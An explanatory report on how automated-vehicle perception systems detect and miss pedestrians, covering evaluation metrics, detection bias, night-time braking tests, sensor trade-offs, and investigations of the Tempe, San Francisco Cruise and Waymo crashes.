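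If the detector misses her for one second, the car travels 11.2 metres and is then 4.8 metres from her. It covers that distance before the brakes act and hits her at 25 mph. Her risk of serious injury is about one in three by Monfort and Mueller's formula.

The single missed frame did no harm only because the car had distance to spare. If she had been exactly 14.5 metres away, the same missed frame would have led to an impact at about 9 mph.

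A detector's misses are not independent, because whatever hid a person in one frame (a dark coat, an odd posture, a shadow) is usually still there in the next. If they were independent, a detector that misses a person in 20% of frames would miss that person in ten consecutive frames only about once in ten million times. A 1% miss rate may mean that the detector misses every pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred, which tracking software can bridge, or that it misses one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame. A miss rate averaged over separate images cannot distinguish the two.

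### Why average accuracy is a poor measure of safety

Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are sets of street images in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. A detection usually counts as correct if the overlap between the detector's box and the annotator's box is at least half of the area they cover together. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real people the detector finds, so recall is one minus the miss rate. Researchers usually score a detector by averaging its precision over different levels of recall, or its miss rate over different false-alarm rates.

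Both scores give every annotated person in the test images equal weight, so a pedestrian the car has already passed counts as much as one stepping off the kerb in front of it. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), which analyses 44 detection networks, criticises this because missing someone in a distant crowd matters less than missing someone directly in front of the car. It also proposes sorting false alarms by type, because detecting the same pedestrian twice does less harm than detecting a pedestrian where there is nobody.

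*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) measures how often a detector finds the object that the car has to brake for. It uses three sets of driving recordings and counts only frames in which the car needed to brake. The detector's first pass contained the decisive object, the one making the greatest demand on the car, in 85%, 90% and 70% of those frames. With the car's speed doubled in the calculation, the figures fell to 72%, 84% and 67%, probably because a faster car has to react to things further away, which look smaller.

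*Check Your Blind Spots* proposes a method that gives the planner hypothetical objects to find where an undetected object would matter, then examines those parts of the image again. At the recorded speed, this raised the three figures to 92%, 97% and 96%. It did less well for people outside vehicles, recovering only 24% to 45% of the pedestrians and cyclists that the first pass had missed.

### A metric for the pedestrians who matter

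Several research groups have tried to build such weighting into the score. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues call an object critical if the car has to perceive it to avoid a dangerous situation (*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Older tests of criticality mostly suit encounters between two vehicles. Time to collision, the best known, divides the gap by the closing speed, so it can be infinite for a pedestrian who is about to turn into the road.

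Their metric works in four steps:

1. It draws the area a pedestrian could reach within a set time, assuming a speed of 2.8 m/s. The area is roughly a circle, shifted a little forwards because turning round takes time.
2. It draws the area the car could reach in the same time, given its speed and how sharply it can steer.
3. If the two areas overlap, the pedestrian is critical.
4. Whatever the overlap, any pedestrian on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance is critical. The zone never shrinks below 6 metres, so that a stationary car still takes account of someone crossing in front of it.

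To test the metric, Gamerdinger and colleagues needed to know which road users were critical, so they labelled about 5.5 million objects in 161,744 frames of DeepAccident, a set of simulated crashes. One kind of label marks an object as critical if it counts as critical under each of three older metrics. The other comes from comparing the car's known route with the area each road user could reach. The table gives results for pedestrians. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

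| Metric | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Time to accident | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| RSS safe distances | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| New metric | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Time to collision misses nearly every critical pedestrian, while time to accident marks almost everybody as critical. The new metric is clearly better than either, and than RSS. But its recall is 0.45, so it fails to flag more than half of the pedestrians labelled critical, and a tester who used it to choose which missed detections count would leave out most of the dangerous ones. The printed figures are also inconsistent, since the harmonic mean of 0.96 and 0.45 is 0.61.

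The assumed speed is also too low for runners. Gamerdinger and colleagues describe 2.8 m/s as fast walking and intend it as a high estimate, but an easy run is about 3.5 m/s. After three seconds at that speed, a runner would be 2.1 metres beyond the furthest point the metric allows for.

The researchers also trained statistical models to predict the labels from each object's type, size, position and relative velocity. The best, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined), reached an F1 of 0.94 across all road users (the paper's abstract gives 0.96), against 0.35 for RSS. The random forest's score is probably somewhat too high, because they chose each model's decision threshold on the test data. The labels come from geometry and older metrics, so a high score shows that the model has learned those rules, which real streets may not follow. The work makes a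 good case for weighting missed detections by danger, but the metric is not yet ready to be used to certify a perception system.

### What false alarms cost

A developer could drive the miss rate close to zero by letting the car brake for anything that might be a person. Detectors give each candidate a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the developer sets the score below which the system ignores it. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured how this threshold affects the miss rates of eight detectors in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, missed 6% of pedestrians when it kept every candidate, 31% with a threshold of 0.5 and 62% with a threshold of 0.75. The miss rate of the most reliable detector, Cascade R-CNN, rose only from 1% to 11%, so a car with a better detector can ignore doubtful candidates and still miss far fewer pedestrians.

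With a low detection threshold, the system mistakes shadows, posters and reflections for pedestrians. Even if only one frame in 10,000 produced a false pedestrian, software that processes ten frames a second would produce one about every 17 minutes of driving. Braking hard for a false pedestrian endangers whoever is behind. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance covered during their reaction time. At 25 mph with a 1.5-second reaction time, that is 17 metres. Someone following one second behind has 11 metres and will run into the car.

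*RAMS* (2026) shows the same trade-off in detectors small enough to run on a vehicle's own computer. The smallest version found 24% of the pedestrians and cyclists in a set of street images, and 62% of its detections were correct. The largest found 59%, but 34% of its detections were correct. The software switches to a larger version when the current one detects a person, which helps little when the smallest version misses about three people in four.

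Developers can filter out false alarms by waiting for a possible person to appear in several frames in a row. Requiring three frames instead of one delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels 2.2 metres. It is better for the car to slow gently after one doubtful frame and brake hard only if the next frames confirm the person. Slowing from 25 to 20 mph shortens the stopping distance from 14.5 to 10.2 metres, and doing so gently gives the driver behind time to react.

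### Who is missed: children and people with darker skin

Outsiders can rarely test a robotaxi's perception system. Instead, researchers run open-source detectors on street photographs, and safety organisations drive ordinary cars at dummies to test automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. Neither kind of result applies directly to robotaxis, many of which add lidar and much more computing power.

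The evidence on children is the most consistent. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the detectors of its day were clearly worse at detecting children than adults. In 2023, King's College London announced a larger study of eight open-source detectors in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reported in *Greater risk of being hit* that, in the study's first version, detection was 19.67% more accurate for adults than for children and 7.52% more accurate for light-skinned than for dark-skinned pedestrians.

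In the revised version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that the share of children the detectors missed was on average 20.14 percentage points higher than the share of adults. The gap between men and women was 1.19 points, and the gap by skin tone had shrunk to 0.44 points. The finding on children remained after the revision, but the overall finding on skin tone, which had been in the headline, largely disappeared.

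That does not settle whether skin tone affects detection, because only one of the four image collections, from the United States, had skin-tone labels, and only for 3,513 people. According to the 2023 announcement, the gap widened in low light and low contrast. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Li and colleagues found that the detectors missed a larger share of women than of men at night.

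Children's smaller size probably explains part of the gap. A child 1.1 metres tall appears as tall in the image at 19 metres as a 1.75-metre adult does at 30. A detector that needs a certain height in pixels and first detects the adult at 30 metres would therefore not detect the child until 19, just under the 20 metres that a car at 30 mph needs to stop. Size may not explain all of the gap, because Li and colleagues counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing blocking them from view. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which describes a thermal detector for young pedestrians, points to the training data, because the standard image collections do not label age and often contain too few children in varied conditions.

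### Side views and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked at posture in photographs of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight open-source detectors they tested missed 22% of the pedestrians on average. When something hid an ankle, knee or hip, the miss rate rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for an arm or shoulder joint and 5 for part of the head. A person stepping out from behind a parked car shows the head and shoulders first, a view the detectors handle badly.

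The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front (by 3 points) or from behind (by 6 points). They missed people standing with straight legs about 7 points more often than people with their legs apart or bent, and people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms. A runner's bent knees and elbows should therefore make her slightly easier to detect than someone waiting at the kerb, although she is harder to detect from the side, which is how she appears when she crosses ahead of a car.

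### Wheelchairs, canes and scooters

Liu and colleagues used the Montreal recordings to test how well detectors handle mobility aids. They trained seven detectors on images of graduate students using wheelchairs, walkers and canes. When a predicted box had to overlap the labelled box by at least half, the best average precision was 89% for people in wheelchairs and 66% for pedestrians without aids. It was only 27% for cane users, mostly because the detectors confused them with other pedestrians.

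That confusion is harmless for braking, since the car stops for a pedestrian with or without a cane, but the system loses a clue that the person may need longer to cross. A wheelchair user is in more danger if the detector takes them for a small vehicle or a static obstacle. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists this risk, along with the wheelchair's low profile. The Montreal result suggests that training fixes much of the problem, but suitable data are scarce. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that one of the main datasets consists of indoor scenes such as hospitals. The Montreal data were recorded in one car park on one day, by a camera on a 4-metre pole, with volunteers who did not normally use the aids.

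Zhang and colleagues also describe e-scooter riders and skateboarders as under-studied and hard to tell from pedestrians when moving. An e-scooter at 20 km/h covers 5.6 metres in a second. If the system assumes the rider is moving at walking pace, its predicted position is off by about 4 metres after one second.

Cyclists are easier to detect, because most driving datasets treat them as a separate type. Detectors still miss more of them when the images differ from those used in training. Turkcan's pole camera has a fisheye lens, and a standard detector found only 35% of the bicycles and motorcycles in simulated fisheye images. After training on such images, it found 75%. When detection works, emergency braking can help cyclists considerably. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study Revealed That Crash Frequency was Reduced* (2025) summarises a simulation in which emergency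 braking cut crashes by up to 88% and 94% in two scenarios, one with a cyclist emerging from behind an obstruction.

### Darkness and reflective clothing

About 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2023 happened at night, according to *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA. Driver-assistance braking has been weakest at night. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have almost no effect on dark roads.

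*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) reports the institute's clothing tests. Kidd and Spivey drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing at a right angle, and varied its clothing and the lighting on the crossing. The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2% of runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table shows how much of their speed the Honda and the Mazda lost on average before reaching the dummy, with low beams and at 0, 10 and 20 lux. Federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

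| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0%, 9%, 39% | 30%, 31%, 84% |
| White | 0%, 95%, 62% | 38%, 33%, 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0%, 0%, 0% | 53%, 58%, 62% |
| Reflective strips on limbs | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The strips are the most troubling case because neither car slowed at all for them. Road workers wear similar strips because moving points of light on the joints help drivers recognise a person. More street lighting did not reliably help the cars. The Subaru's results show that a production car can cope with all these outfits, so Kidd and Spivey suspect that the other two cars have inadequate hardware or detection software that is too brittle.

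AAA tested four newer cars in 2025, also at 25 mph, with a dummy in ordinary clothing and then in the high-visibility outfit that road workers wear. At night the cars avoided the dummy in ordinary clothing in 12 of 20 runs, while their 2019 counterparts had avoided it in none. High-visibility clothing raised the total only to 13 of 20, but results differed by car. The Honda Accord avoided the dummy in ordinary clothing in two of five runs and did not react to the high-visibility dummy at all. The Toyota Camry avoided both every time, and the Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3 did better with the high-visibility dummy.

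The Malibu's night runs also show the effect of late detection. The car stopped 1.2 metres short of the ordinary dummy when it began braking 8.9 metres away. When it began at about 7 metres, it hit the dummy at 11 km/h in one run and 21 km/h in another. In a fourth run it began at 8.8 metres but braked less hard and hit the dummy at 35 km/h. In the fifth it never reacted and hit the dummy at 39 km/h.

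Robotaxis may do much better, since lidar supplies its own light and their software has to work without an attentive driver to make up for its misses. But any detector, whatever its sensor, must be trained on examples, and these tests give operators good reason to check specifically whether their systems detect people in road workers' clothing.

### The skateboarder who moved too fast

*PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design falls short. In the example, detection algorithms ignore a person on a skateboard because the person moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data walk.

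A filter meant to prevent false alarms can cause the system to miss a runner. The camera software detects something shaped like a pedestrian, and the tracking software measures its speed as 5 m/s, but the system has learned that pedestrians move at 1 to 2 m/s. Either the label or the speed appears to be wrong, so the filter discards the object as an error, even though each component has worked as designed.

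A runner has the same shape as the skateboarder and is faster in a sprint. Even an easy run of 3.5 m/s is well above walking speed. Most datasets count runners as pedestrians, so a system that learned how pedestrians move mainly from walkers may discard a runner or predict that she will move at walking speed. Her pose helps the image detector but doesn't prevent either error.

A sound design keeps tracking any solid moving object whatever its label, predicts its path from its measured speed, and uses the label only to widen the range of things the object might do. Unstable classification was also one of the failures in the Tempe crash. More varied data would help too, and Gu and colleagues cite another standard, ISO 8800, under which data should vary in size, age and pose. Zhang and colleagues describe newer detectors that accept a text description, such as "person in a wheelchair", and can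 find types of road user for which they had no labelled training examples. These detectors depend less on fixed categories, but a speed filter could still discard what they find.

### Cameras, lidar, radar and thermal sensing

No single sensor covers all these cases. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (Anowar, 2026) compares the four main types for use at junctions. The ranges come from particular devices at one intersection in Colorado Springs, and those of other models differ.

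| Sensor | Strengths | Weaknesses for detecting people |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fine detail and colour at low cost | Glare, darkness and bad weather |
| Lidar | Accurate 3D positions; 100 to 120 m range | Rain and fog scatter the pulses |
| Radar | Works in bad weather; 400 m range for vehicles | Weak echoes from people, who are easy to misclassify |
| Thermal camera | Finds warm bodies in the dark | Low resolution and no surface texture |

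At 30 mph, a car can stop within 31 metres even on a wet road and with a one-second delay, so in city driving, reliable recognition close to the car matters more than maximum range. Radar is useful for estimating speed because it directly measures an object's motion towards or away from it. But a pedestrian crossing at a right angle has almost no such motion apart from the car's own approach.

Whether combining sensors reduces misses depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a camera misses 10% of people and a lidar 5%, and their misses are independent. If the car responds when either sensor detects someone, it misses 0.5%. If it responds only when both do, to suppress false alarms, it misses 14.5%, which is worse than either sensor alone. The 0.5% figure is optimistic because the misses are not fully independent. Heavy rain degrades both camera and lidar, and a small child is a small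 target for both.

### Sensors on poles and warnings by radio

A roadside sensor that detects a hidden person and alerts the car by radio could greatly raise the car's safe speed. For the runner hidden 2 metres from the car's path, the safe speed was about 2 mph. If a camera on a traffic-light pole detected her two seconds before she reached the path, and the radio link added 0.3 seconds to the car's delay, the same formula would allow 37 mph.

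That figure holds only if the car brakes for her at once. Two seconds before she reaches the car's path, she is 7 metres from it, perhaps still on the pavement, and most people at that point turn or stop at the kerb. The roadside sensor gives the ADS her position sooner, but the ADS still has to predict whether she will run into the road. If it braked hard for everyone within 7 metres of the road, the false-alarm problem would return and be worse than before.

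Published roadside systems are at an early stage. Anowar proposes combining all four sensor types with radio messages and adjustable traffic signals, but has not built or tested the complete system. His evidence comes from recordings at three German junctions, where pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users made up about half of the 53,319 detections. He infers that people are usually far from any one sensor, even at a junction fitted with several, because 83% of the bounding boxes around pedestrians were small. Close encounters per frame varied about tenfold between eight locations, which suggests where a city should install equipment first.

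Turkcan has built a prototype that warns people with sound and flashing lights, without requiring anyone to carry a device. In a simulation of 24 scripted situations, it raised the alarm in 93.3% of the dangerous cases and stayed silent in 92.3% of the harmless ones. It gave an average of 3.3 seconds' warning. Those are good results for one camera, although one needless alarm in every 13 harmless encounters could teach people to ignore it. The simulation covered conflicts between cyclists and pedestrians, so it does not show how an automated car would use the same data.

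Radio warnings can make a car safer if the ADS uses them only as a reason to slow down. If the car receives no warning, there may be nobody behind the van, but it may also be that the street has no roadside sensor, the link has failed, or the roadside detector has missed a child whom the car's own sensors cannot see either.

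## What went wrong when automated vehicles hit pedestrians?

An automated vehicle records what its sensors register and what its software does with the data, so investigators can often find what went wrong. The detector may have missed the person, or the software may have misclassified them or predicted the wrong path. A parked vehicle may have hidden them until the car was too close to stop. After an impact, the car may lose track of where the person is. Investigators have documented two crashes in detail, one in Tempe in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. In both, the sensors registered the woman well before the car hit her, and the failures came later.

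### Tempe: a vehicle, an unknown object, a bicycle

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, where the speed limit was 45 mph, at a point without a crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself towards her with an employee at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

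| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (by lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
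| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. Without that history it had no speed for the object, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Once a classification had lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software also considered where objects of that type usually go. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane usually follow the lane, so when it classified the pedestrian as one of these, it predicted that she would travel north in the lane beside the car's. For about four seconds, it predicted that she would either stand still or move along the road, while she was walking across it.

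Classifying Herzberg correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough for Uber's software to predict her path. The software assumed that pedestrians near a crosswalk intended to cross, but assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It could predict that someone would cross in the middle of a block only from their measured speed, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that it never classified Herzberg as one because she was not at a crosswalk and Uber's design did not allow for jaywalkers. Yet Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars drove themselves.

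The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop. She was roughly 108 metres away when the radar first registered her, and at its speed the car needed about 38 metres to stop, assuming the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking of the earlier examples. It could therefore have avoided hitting her if it had started responding as late as about two seconds before impact. She first becomes visible in the recordings from the car's forward cameras at about that time, though investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see considerably better there than the recordings suggest. Radar and lidar gave the software more than three additional seconds, during which it kept changing how it classified her.

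### Tempe: one second without braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact (the preliminary report had put it at 1.3). Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their maximum. If a hazard called for braking beyond these limits, the software treated it as an emergency and held back the brakes for one second. During that second it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms.

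Uber had designed the car to brake as hard as the limits allowed after that second only if doing so would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe. In this case the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay would have lowered the impact speed to about 31 mph. According to Hussain and colleagues' pooled estimate, that would have cut her risk of death from about 60% to about 30%. It would also have given her slightly longer to get clear. Volvo simulated the crash with the car's original emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's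 movement, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result would probably have been somewhat worse.

Uber relied on the operator to step in, but phone records show that she was streaming a television show. She looked down at the centre console about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving on public roads that evening. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

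Investigators described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention in people who supervise a machine that rarely fails. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one in autumn 2017, and it seldom checked the videos that would have shown them using their phones. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. Toxicology tests had found methamphetamine in her blood. Crossing outside a crosswalk is an ordinary mistake that the software should have allowed for, and the operator's phone use was only the reason nobody corrected the software's errors.

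### San Francisco: a collision the software did not anticipate

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and sent her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

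The Cruise car and the Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down.

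Oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in plain view of the Cruise car's cameras. About a second later the software dropped its track of her, then classified and tracked her only intermittently.

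The pedestrian entered the car's lane about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at 18.4 mph. Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided her, but at a deceleration of 7 m/s² this would have required the brakes to act within about 0.2 seconds. With a half-second delay, the car would have hit her at about 13 mph. Instead, it sped up slightly, sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, and hit her at 18.6 mph. It braked because it had detected something in the road, which it treated as a possible vulnerable road user even though it had lost track of her.

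The stop was demanding because the car had sped up after she left its lane. At its earlier speed of 13.5 mph, it could have stopped easily, in 5.6 metres, even with the half-second delay.

Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that it was "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event. Koopman replies that Exponent itself thought some drivers would have braked or swerved, and that the Cruise car had registered warning signs: a pedestrian stranded in traffic, another car heading for her, and then that car braking hard. A developer can make its cars slow down when a person nearby is in obvious danger, even though it cannot train the software on every chain of events.

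### After the impact

The collision detection system recorded an impact on the side of the car, although the front bumper had hit the pedestrian. At that distance the car's own body largely hid her from its lidar. The front left wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact.

The Cruise car set off again 0.05 seconds later. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after certain collisions to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent traced the decision to move to three errors about the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own position. An emergency stop would have kept the car where it was.

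The car reached 7.7 mph with her trapped underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on its left side throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. One wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software treated this as a fault in the car and stopped it 8.8 seconds after the first impact. If it had not stopped then, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

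Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could tell that it had hit someone, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that a car that has probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her should not move until a person approves. Exponent also wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

### What Cruise told regulators

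Cruise (2024) filed a report containing Quinn Emanuel's findings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise briefed several agencies that day, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Its representatives did not mention the dragging to either agency. They planned to play a 45-second video and, in their words, let the "video speak for itself". In three of the day's meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

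Some agencies were informed. NHTSA had a copy of the full video within hours, and the city's police, fire and transport officials saw it and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Journalists saw a version that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed their car for the first collision.

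The law firm also concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose everything. This conclusion deserves some caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators and could not establish for certain which video the DMV saw. The DMV maintains that it saw no footage of the dragging and learned of it from another agency. Smith (2024), a legal commentator on the report, notes that it quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Smith also notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day written report to NHTSA.

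The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The episode matters beyond Cruise because the operator holds nearly all the evidence, and neither the injured person nor the regulator can reconstruct a crash like this without its recordings.

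### Other failures in 2025 and 2026

A stopped school bus can hide a child as completely as the parked vehicle did in Santa Monica, which is why the law requires drivers to stop for it. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) describes a Waymo car that failed to stop in 2025 for a bus with its red lights flashing, stop sign out and crossing arm extended. Federal regulators opened an investigation, and Waymo recalled and updated the software. Whether the car missed the signals or detected them and drove on, it could not have confirmed that nobody was behind the bus.

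In November 2025, in Scottsdale, Arizona, a Waymo car stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. According to the federal crash report quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the car stayed on his foot until emergency crews arrived and lifted it. He had moderate injuries. Neither "always pull over" nor "never move" is a safe rule after contact, since the Cruise car did harm by moving and this one by staying still. The car, or a remote operator, needs to know where the person's body is in relation to the wheels, but roof-mounted sensors have their poorest view there.

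There is less evidence from outside the United States. On 6 December 2025 a robotaxi run by the Chinese company Hello hit two people near a pedestrian crossing in Zhuzhou and trapped one underneath. Zhou and Lin report in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger* that bystanders and police lifted the car to free the victim. Both people went to hospital. The authorities had issued no accident report when Yicai's *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou* appeared five days later. Police have since commissioned technical tests, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Without published results, nobody outside the investigation can tell at which step the car failed.

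### Deaths involving cars with nobody at the wheel

The Tempe car had a person in the driver's seat. The first fatal US collision involving a car without one happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that the crash killed a passenger in another vehicle.

The first vulnerable road user to die was a motorcyclist. A Waymo car was slowing to turn into a driveway and slowed further because pedestrians were in it. The motorcyclist, who was following too closely, hit the car and landed in the next lane, where a hit-and-run driver killed him. *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault*, a Brad Ideas blog post, describes the crash and suggests the car could have given up the turn and driven on.

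The post mainly covers the first pedestrian death, in Dallas in August 2026. A man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk late at night when an SUV going 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit him and threw him about 30 feet into the oncoming lane, where an empty Waymo was approaching at 24 mph. According to the company, the Waymo had detected him from about 150 feet (46 metres) away as he stepped into the far side of the road, and had slowed in case he crossed. It was down to 5 mph when he struck its left rear side, and it stopped at once. He died in hospital. Police said nobody was at fault. Most of the detail about the Waymo's behaviour comes from Waymo, but FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* gives a police account with the same sequence of impacts.

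The crashes in Dallas and San Francisco began in almost the same way, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car. The Waymo in Dallas had slowed by 19 mph because a man was in the road on the far side, whereas the Cruise car in San Francisco had sped up by 8 mph while a woman was directly in front of it. The man's fatal injuries are much more likely to have come from the SUV that hit him at 35 mph than from contact with the Waymo at 5 mph. Brad Ideas notes that he might have missed the Waymo if it had not braked, because it would already have passed. No automated driving system could have relied on that, and braking was the right choice given what the car could detect.

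Westword, a Denver newspaper, counted these three fatal collisions involving Waymo in August 2026 and reported that the company's cars were not considered at fault in any of them. None of the victims was a cyclist.

Deaths involving driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive driver, should be counted separately. In one such case, a Tesla reportedly using its "Full Self-Driving" feature killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California, on 22 October 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*).

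### Mechanisms and rates

A case report can show that a failure is possible and how it unfolds. The Tempe data show that the software tracked a pedestrian for over five seconds and the car still hit her. But case reports cannot show how often such failures happen, because nobody records the many times a car misclassifies a pedestrian who then crosses safely, and because investigators choose which crashes to study in depth for their severity and novelty.

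Counts of crash reports don't show how often automated vehicles hit people, because NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving system is driving, including those that send someone to hospital, whoever caused them. In July 2026 a driver making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into a Waymo that had already stopped. Waymo had to report the crash, and The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* contains the text of the report. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a crash in Los Angeles the same month, in which a driver hit a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and ran into a Waymo. The cyclist and the pedestrian were both seriously injured, but neither was hit by an automated vehicle.

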